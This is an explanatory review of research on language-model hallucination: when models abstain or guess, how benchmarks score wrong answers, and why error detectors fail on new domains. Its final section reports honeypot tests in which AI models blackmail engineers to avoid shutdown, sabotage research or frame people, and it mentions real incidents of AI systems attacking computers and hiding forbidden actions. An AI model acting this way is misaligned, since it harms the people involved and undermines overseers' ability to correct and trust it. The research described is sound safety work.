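| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without an instruction, o4-mini gave more right answers than GPT-5-mini, but only because it almost never abstained. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead. Guessing raised GPT-5-mini's right answers by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 56, so abstaining had prevented roughly ten errors for every right answer it withheld. That tradeoff is good in most situations, but it lowers the model's score when only accuracy is measured.

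The main experiment used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With the fix, the model answered each question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows results without and with the fix. A score with a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the wrong answers in the third column can be calculated from the score and the share of right answers.

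| Model | Right, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score, rule stated, no penalty | Score, rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

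When the questions stated no rule, the fix reduced both wrong and right answers in every model. GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so the fix is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the credit for a right one. Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones, so the penalty would have to be more than about half the credit.

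With the rule stated, the fix improved every score, even without a penalty. In the version without a penalty, the rule was never to abstain, so the fix used a different prompt that had the model choose the better of its two answers. GPT-5's rise from 0.50 to 0.51 therefore shows that a second attempt helps a little when the model has to guess, not that abstaining no longer lowers the score.

With a penalty of 1, most of the benefit also came from the fix itself. When GPT-5 was scored with this penalty but not told about it, it got 0.05 without the fix and 0.28 with it. Telling the model about the penalty raised these scores to 0.18 and 0.30, so the instruction helped the unmodified model much more than the one that already compared its answers.

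The models did not follow the threshold rule closely. They abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but without the fix, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered. Comparing two answers also can't catch errors the model makes both times, such as the persistent errors Kim and colleagues found.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how certain an answer must be. In ordinary use, a model has to infer this from the request, as it may also have to infer whether the user wants it to follow a document or correct it. Someone who asks about a drug dose presumably wants more certainty than someone who asks for a guess at a quiz question. A test that doesn't state the required certainty could measure whether models recognize this difference, but people would first have to agree on how harmful each error is.

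### Saying less about a picture

A model that describes a photograph can avoid errors without abstaining if it leaves out the objects it is unsure about. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues asked whether this explains the success of some fixes for vision-language models, which take images as well as text (*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, 2026). They tested six fixes, none of which needs retraining, on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Some of the fixes compare the model's predictions with and without a clear view of the image, and others adjust its attention or activations.

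One measure of hallucination comes from CHAIR, a test that checks captions for objects absent from the photograph. It counts the captions with at least one such object, so a longer caption has more chances to fail. Suppose each object that a model mentions has a 5% chance of being absent. A caption that names ten objects then has a 40% chance of containing an error, and one that names five has a 23% chance. A fix that halved the number of objects named would greatly lower the score even if the model recognized objects no better than before.

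Fazli and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the objects in the photographs the models mentioned. On CHAIR, the correlation between this share and the hallucination score was 0.73, so fixes with fewer hallucinations tended to leave out more real objects. The correlation was 0.70 on AMBER, another test of image descriptions. AFTER, the fix with the lowest hallucination rate on AMBER, also reduced the share of real objects mentioned. Two others, VCD and M3ID, made the descriptions more detailed and increased both hallucinations and correct mentions.

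But two fixes, CAAC and CEI, reduced hallucination on CHAIR while the share of real objects the model mentioned stayed about the same, so a model can become more accurate on that test without saying less. None of the six fixes both reduced hallucination and increased the number of real objects mentioned, compared with the unmodified model. Fazli and Ziwei Zhu, who co-wrote the study, also helped develop CAAC and CEI, so an independent comparison would be useful.

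The researchers also tested the fixes on MMStar, a set of questions that require looking at the image. It scores the accuracy of each answer, so a model gains nothing by leaving out details. No fix improved average accuracy in more than one of the three models. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and fix raised the score for perceiving fine details by more than one point. Some changes were large but inconsistent. For example, AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 6.4 points in mathematics but lowered it by 10.4 in science and technology.

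Shorter descriptions can explain a lower hallucination score on CHAIR but not the losses on MMStar. The fixes may have interfered with how the models process images, though Fazli and colleagues did not look for a cause. They describe the link between hallucination and detail only as a pattern in the scores. They also kept each method's original settings, even for models the method's developers had never tried, so better tuning might avoid some of the losses.

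### Expressing doubt instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should answer even when it is uncertain, but make its doubt clear. They define a hallucination as a confident error, which is narrower than the usual definition, so a wrong answer presented as a guess does not count.

In the example of the model with weak separation, abstaining on all but the high-confidence questions left 36 right answers and 4 wrong ones. If the model instead answers everything and expresses doubt about the other 60 answers, the user gets all 75 right answers and all 25 wrong ones, but 21 of the wrong answers come with a warning.

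The warning is useful only if it varies with the model's confidence. A model that adds "I might be mistaken" to every answer gives the user no help in choosing which ones to check. Yona and colleagues therefore compare two quantities for each statement. The model's confidence is

confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / repeated answers)

where the researchers ask the same question many times and count the answers that contradict the statement. The other quantity, decisiveness, is the probability that a reader would give the statement on the basis of its wording alone. In practice, another language model estimates it. The score for a response is

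faithfulness = 1 − average |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model says a singer was born in 1961, and four of ten repeated answers contradict it, so its confidence is 0.6. If it writes "She was born in 1961", a reader might take this as certain. Its decisiveness is then 1, and the response scores 0.6. If it writes "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure", and a reader would give this a 60% chance of being true, the response scores 1.

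Current models usually score 0.5 to 0.7 on a version of this measure that gives equal weight to every level of confidence. A score of 0.5 means the wording has no connection to the model's confidence. Yona and colleagues think matching wording to confidence is easier than perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones, because it depends only on the model. A developer can check whether a model's wording matches its repeated answers without knowing the singer's real year of birth.

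For the same reason, a high score does not mean the answers are true. A model that gives the same wrong year all ten times it is asked has a confidence of 1, so by this measure it should state the year firmly. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and expect that only better knowledge will remove them. The threshold rule also requires calibration, because answers that the model repeats 60% of the time may be right more or less often than that. Post-training tends to weaken calibration, as it did in GPT-4.

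Expressing doubt does not give the model any new information about which answers are wrong, so its frontier does not change. But it lets the user, who usually knows better how serious an error would be, decide what to do with an uncertain answer. Someone might accept an answer with 75% confidence for a quiz but check it before writing a prescription. The user therefore does not need to state a penalty in advance. However, the method depends on people noticing and using the warnings. Like a two-part answer about a document, it also does not help a program that needs a single value.

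Some users may also prefer confident answers and find constant warnings tiresome. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can mark only the doubtful parts of a long answer, such as a date or a line of code.

Training a model to express doubt is difficult because the right examples depend on which facts the model has learned. Training it to express doubt about one of those facts teaches it to report uncertainty it doesn't have. A fixed set of examples can also become wrong as training changes the model's knowledge. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as expressing doubt whenever a question contains a rare name, which could fail on other kinds of questions. Researchers have reported promising results from prompting, fine-tuning and steering, but Yona and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved.

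A model with a search tool can look up an answer instead of guessing or abstaining. It still has to determine when to search and how much to rely on the result. Yona and colleagues note that current search agents often look up facts they could answer correctly without searching, and that testing only the final answer does not reveal this.

### Accuracy and wrong answers in current models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. The test began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer cancels out one right answer (a penalty of 1). In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, which compares AI models, removed questions that had become too easy.

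On the November 2026 leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a lower score of 46. The other figures in this table follow from the published ones and are approximate:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
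| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

With these figures, Claude Fable 5.1 is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the value of a right one, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if the penalty is larger.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which has a different meaning from the share of wrong answers. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully right:

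hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, and Claude Fable 5.1's works out to roughly 70%, although only about 22% of its answers are wrong. The rate can mislead when models differ in knowledge. A model with 90 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 5 abstentions has a rate of 50%, while one with 50 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 45 abstentions has a rate of 10%, even though it makes as many errors and is right far less often. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the older questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer.

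Some prominent rankings now reward abstention. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the company's general index of AI models, and avoiding hallucination makes up another 5%. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, guessing instead of abstaining improves this part of the index only if the guess is more than about 58% likely to be right, whereas any guess would help if only accuracy counted.

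Scores have risen quickly since the test appeared in November 2025, when the best model scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. At the time, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the lead of Anthropic's models to their low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. A year later, an Anthropic model has the highest accuracy, and Google's models have the lowest hallucination rates.

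These figures don't show why two models differ. Gemini 4 Carbon might separate its right and wrong answers better than Claude Fable 5.1, or it might just require more confidence before it answers. Their knowledge, training and instructions may also differ. The rise since 2025 could also come from more knowledge, better separation or a greater willingness to abstain.

The number of right answers that each model withheld is unknown. Gemini 4 Carbon did not fully answer 37 of every 100 questions, and its abstentions lost few right answers if it would have been right on only 4 of those, but many if it would have been right on 20. Researchers could find out by telling each model to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. They could then repeat the test with several stated penalties for wrong answers and plot each model's right answers against its error rate. A model that gave more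 right answers at every error rate would have the better frontier.

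## Fixes tested on new domains and new situations

A model could abstain more accurately if it had a reliable warning that its answer was wrong. To get such a warning, some researchers train a small program, called a detector, to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. A developer could use the detector to block doubtful answers or send them to a person, but only if it works on questions unlike those it was trained on.

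To test whether a fix transfers, researchers fit a detector in one domain, such as trivia, and test it in another, such as law, using the same measure in both. They can test steering directions and sets of training examples in the same way. Because the measure doesn't change, disagreement among metrics can't explain a lower score in the new domain.

A detector of wrong answers can score lower on a new domain for more than one reason. Suppose a detector trained on trivia has an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.55 on law (0.5 is chance). The model's activations may contain no sign of which legal answers are wrong, in which case no detector that reads them could do better. Or they may contain a different sign from the one in trivia, which the detector missed. Researchers can separate these cases by training another detector on legal questions. If it scores 0.80 on new legal questions, the activations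 do contain a sign and the first detector missed it. If it also scores 0.55, the sign may be absent, although a better detector might find it.

### Hallucination neurons in six domains

A neuron in a language model is a unit that computes a single number at each step. Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict whether it would hallucinate on general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether such neurons also predict hallucination in other domains in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*.

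They measured each neuron's contribution to an answer as

contribution = activation × ‖*w*‖

where *w* is the list of weights through which the neuron affects the rest of the model, and ‖*w*‖ is its length as a vector. A neuron with an activation of 2 and weights of length 3 contributes 6. A detector then learns to predict hallucination from the contributions of all the neurons, with a penalty that makes it ignore most of them. The few it still uses are the hallucination neurons for that domain.

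The six domains were trivia, law (identifying what a court decided), finance (judging the tone of news), science (school exam questions), morality (judging everyday conduct) and code (spotting security flaws). Vaddi and Vaddi took 1,000 questions from each and used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a separate detector for each model and domain, then tested it in all six domains, using new questions in its own. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the five models:

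| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Law | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Morality | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

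The detectors averaged 0.783 in their own domain and 0.563 elsewhere, so they lost more than three-quarters of their advantage over guessing. All five models showed a large drop. Even the detectors trained on code did poorly on code, so it offered little signal to detectors trained on other domains. But excluding code raises the averages only slightly, to 0.82 and 0.59.

In the other five domains, the activations did contain a usable signal, but detectors trained on other domains mostly missed it. This doesn't show that each domain needs its own neurons, because each detector was trained on a single domain and nothing in its training favored neurons that work in several. Training a detector on five domains and testing it on the sixth would better test whether a shared signal exists.

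The choice of neurons is also partly arbitrary. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a detector on the same domain with a different random seed, they often got different neurons. The average overlap was equivalent to two sets of 100 neurons sharing about 64. Finding different neurons in law and finance is therefore weak evidence that hallucination works differently in the two domains.

Vaddi and Vaddi counted any answer that did not match the reference as a hallucination. In trivia, such an answer is a false statement of fact, but in finance it is a misjudged tone, and in morality it may be a disagreement with the people who labeled the data. Some of the drop may come from these differences in the kind of error.

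Detectors carried over fairly well between law and science. In one model, Mistral-7B, they scored 0.87 and 0.85 in the two directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both domains depend on structured reasoning. Another possible reason is that both sets of questions are multiple choice. Testing the detectors on legal questions that require a written answer would help separate the two explanations.

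A few detectors did worse than guessing. In Nemotron-4B, the detector trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, so it usually rated right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that some neurons have opposite roles in different domains. But a detector might also respond to the answer itself. If "yes" is usually wrong in the code questions and usually right in the moral ones, a detector that learns to flag "yes" on code will flag right answers on moral questions. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 26 answers.

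Vaddi and Vaddi also tried to use the neurons as a fix, multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, on 200 questions per domain. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate in the same domain by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Since the fix produced no clear gain in its own domain, this result is not an example of failed transfer. A neuron's activity can be a sign of an error without causing it, so neurons that are useful for detecting errors may not be useful for fixing them.

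### A shortcut in the test data

A detector can also score well in its own domain without detecting hallucinations. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) studied detectors for models that answer from supplied text. The leading methods included ReDeEP, which compares how much a model attends to the text with how much its stored knowledge changes the answer, and SAPLMA, which trains a small network on the model's activations. The researchers also tried simpler detectors, including a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the activations.

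They fitted the detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked the hallucinations, and then tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading questions. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-2-7B:

| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.48 |

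The scores on SQuAD are close to chance, but the scores on RAGTruth are misleading too, because a detector can do well there by recognizing which task a response comes from. RAGTruth combines answering questions, summarizing articles and writing texts from structured data. In the test set, 123 of the 150 texts written from data contained a hallucination, compared with 103 of the 300 other responses.

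Dubanowska and colleagues showed this with a rule that flags every text written from data and nothing else. It flags 54% of the answers with hallucinations and 12% of the others. For a rule that gives only yes-or-no flags,

AUROC = (1 + share of hallucinations flagged − share of other answers flagged) / 2

which is (1 + 0.54 − 0.12)/2, or 0.71. The rule ignores the content of the answer, yet it nearly matches ReDeEP. Detectors that read activations could easily have learned the same shortcut, since a linear probe could identify this task from the activations without a single error.

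The shortcut does not help within a single task. Within each task, ReDeEP scored 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on texts written from data. The linear probe scored between 0.64 and 0.69, so roughly half of its advantage over guessing on the full collection had come from differences between tasks. Its fall on SQuAD therefore looks larger than it was, because the real signal it lost had been modest from the start.

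Some detectors may have failed on new tasks only because of a badly placed cutoff. After training on question answering, the detector based on a sparse autoencoder flagged every summary and scored exactly 0.5. This score depends only on the flags, so the detector may still have ranked the summaries usefully. The chest X-ray models similarly ranked patients well but needed different cutoffs. A bad cutoff cannot explain the results for ReDeEP and SAPLMA on SQuAD, because their scores depend on the ranking.

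ReDeEP needs no labeled training examples, but researchers must tune its settings. On a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth (both for Llama-3-8B). ReDeEP could thus detect some signal in Dolly with settings tuned on that dataset, but not with those tuned on RAGTruth.

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with a simple rule based on the data and with a linear probe, and testing it on a dataset not used to tune it. They also suggest detecting something narrower than hallucination in general, such as whether a model recognizes the person or place in a question.

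### Errors that change with the prompt

A detector can also fail on new data because it responds to something that accompanies errors in only some domains. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) presents evidence that many detectors respond to consistency, meaning whether a model gives the same answer when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

One example is a medical question about a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, Llama3-8B chose different drugs, while Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Both models answered the original question incorrectly, so they would get the same score on an ordinary test. Asking again with the options reordered could expose Llama3-8B's error, but Llama3-8B-Instruct's error would look like a confident answer because it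 doesn't change.

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, varying each prompt by shuffling the options, shuffling the examples or rewording the text. They called an answer consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice. A model that picks the same answer in nine of ten versions meets this standard, but one that does so in eight does not.

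Models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how consistently they answered. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, whichever prompt the researchers used. But changing the prompt changed Llama2's answer on about 60% of the questions and Llama3's on 31%. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, most errors were consistent across models.

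The researchers then examined four detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty, using 16 models and three sets of questions. For each model, they compared a detector's average scores on right and wrong answers, and on consistent and inconsistent ones. This gave 12 comparisons of each kind, one for each pairing of detector and question set. The difference between consistent and inconsistent answers was statistically significant in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the difference between right and wrong answers in 6 of 12.

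Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors measure consistency, not correctness. The clearest evidence comes from TruthfulQA, where no detector's average score differed significantly between right and wrong answers, but all four differed between consistent and inconsistent ones. The conclusion is slightly too strong, since half of the comparisons did show a link with correctness. Statistical significance also doesn't measure how well a detector separates individual answers.

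A detector of wrong answers could fail in a new domain even if it works exactly as before, because the signal it measures may no longer be linked to errors. Suppose a detector flags all inconsistent answers and only those. In one domain, 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones are inconsistent, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. In another domain, models consistently repeat popular myths, so only 20% of wrong answers are inconsistent, the same share as among right ones, and the AUROC falls to 0.50. Measuring consistency more precisely would not help, so the developer needs a different signal, such as a check against an outside source.

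Giving a model text from an outside source can make some of its answers less consistent. Ganesh and colleagues used keyword search to find Wikipedia passages and gave them to models. With the passages, the models got more answers consistently right, but some consistent errors became inconsistent. Different wordings of the same question often retrieved different passages, and the model's answer changed with them. A developer who tests such a fix with only one wording would not notice the inconsistency.

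These results cover only multiple-choice questions, and most of the detectors, unlike the hallucination neurons, did not use internal states. Those neurons might also respond to consistency, but nobody has tested this. Researchers could do so by sorting each domain's errors into consistent and inconsistent ones and measuring transfer for each group.

### What the model knows and how certain it is

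Consistent errors can have different causes. A model may have learned a falsehood, or it may know the right answer and still give a wrong one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, therefore divide hallucinations according to whether the model knows the answer and whether it is certain of the one it gives. The four combinations call for different fixes:

- The model knows the answer but is uncertain. A second attempt may bring out the right one.
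- The model knows the answer but is certain of a wrong one. Uncertainty gives no warning, but steering might help.
- The model does not know the answer and is uncertain. It can abstain or look the answer up.
- The model does not know the answer but is certain. It needs better information, and a method that relies on its doubts won't reveal the problem.

To classify errors by knowledge, Simhi and colleagues first asked each model short factual questions directly, several times each. If the model was consistently right, they counted the fact as known and then looked for other prompts with the same meaning that led to a wrong answer. If it consistently failed, they counted the fact as unknown. They did this separately for Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, because the models differ in which facts they have learned and in the errors they make about those facts.

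They checked the classification with steering. Steering adds no facts to a model, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. Steering reduced hallucinations by up to 22% where the model had the answer and by less than 8% where it did not. The check assumes that steering can't help when the model lacks the answer, so it is not fully independent. Because steering helped somewhat in the second group, either that assumption or the classification must be slightly wrong.

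The same steering method would therefore appear weaker in a domain the model knows little about. Similarly, the uncertainty-based fixes that Kim and colleagues tested would appear weaker where more errors are persistent.

Models gave wrong answers with certainty, despite knowing the right ones, in 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the setting. Several existing fixes worked well on average but poorly on these errors. Simhi and colleagues trained probes specifically to detect them, and these probes did 1% to 5% better than the general methods. Probes for errors made despite knowledge also transferred between different prompts that cause such errors. Changing the prompt is a smaller shift than moving from trivia to law, but the result suggests that a detector for one well-defined kind of error may transfer better than a detector for all errors.

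### Training Claude to handle ethical dilemmas

Detectors can only use signals already in a model, whereas training can change how the model behaves. The most detailed evidence on whether such changes carry over to new situations concerns misconduct rather than hallucination. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario where engineers planned to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behavior out of Anthropic's model Claude.

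The misconduct tests were honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In three such tests, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on similar scenarios. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them and trained on about 10,000 responses in which it did not misbehave, but this lowered the misbehavior rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses under an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and to work openly within society's rules. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the responses, which contained more ethical reasoning than the earlier ones. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

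The most efficient training data did not put the AI in a dilemma at all. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical problem and Claude gives careful advice. The table gives the size of each dataset in tokens, which are words or word fragments:

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
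| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

The models trained on the last two datasets did about equally well on the honeypots. The researchers also tested them with an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for many kinds of misconduct. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misconduct on this assessment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Direct training had therefore made the honeypots less useful as a warning, because a model could pass them and still misbehave elsewhere.

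Two released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on artificial honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Training on examples that differ from the test does not transfer automatically. Kutasov and colleagues produced each piece of advice in several steps, and in the last one Claude rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the content of the advice mattered a great deal. They think the advice worked because it explained why some actions are better than others, though they say they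 don't fully understand the effect.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, a large set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When the researchers later applied reinforcement learning to a smaller model, the benefits of the documents persisted and the model's behavior kept improving.

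Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude's earlier safety training left a gap because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, while the honeypots had the model act on its own with software tools. Without guidance for such cases, the model may fall back on patterns from its original training text, which includes science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding tool descriptions to the safety training also helped a little, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

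### Broad transfer and its limits

Training on honeypots fits the definition of a brittle method, because it failed in the audits where training on advice succeeded. The success of training on advice is also enough to refute any general claim that training can change a model's conduct only in situations like its examples. But success in several new situations does not guarantee success in all of them, or show that most training carries over this way.

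Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The first method that Kutasov and colleagues tried in their experiments also had narrow effects. Lindsey mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the newer training methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, so some of these incidents probably involved models with that training.

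Other work supports the view that transfer depends on the method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to train models out of ten kinds of misconduct, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents worked on several tests of the same failure at once, which makes it harder for a method to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three tests for privacy violations, for example.

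Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from its examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then apply different values in new situations, depending on the documents. Someone who tested the alignment examples on only one of these models could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how the examples generalize.

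All of this positive evidence comes from Anthropic or its fellowship program, and related evidence from Google DeepMind is narrower. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines why removing bad examples from training data often fails to remove a behavior. One of the behaviors was blackmail in the same fictional scenario. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not stop the blackmail, but having a different model write the responses did. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that selecting responses with good conduct helped less than improving how they were written. The study did not test whether ethical advice, documents or stories transfer to other models.

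An outside group could test this by training an open model on three datasets of equal size: honeypots with ethical reasoning, ethical advice, and equally careful advice on harmless subjects such as gardening. If the gardening advice worked as well as the ethical advice, the quality of the writing would explain the gain better than the ethical principles would. People who had not seen the training data could design the audits, so that the audits would be less likely to favor one dataset by accident.

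A replication would also show how much the effect depends on Claude. Kutasov and colleagues point out that their methods rely on Anthropic's training system, tests and constitution, and that other base models may respond differently. Since Claude's behavior changed with the name of the AI in the scenario, the advice may have worked partly by strengthening a character that Claude already had. If the same training failed on a model without such a character, the results for Claude would still be valid, but other developers would need a different method.
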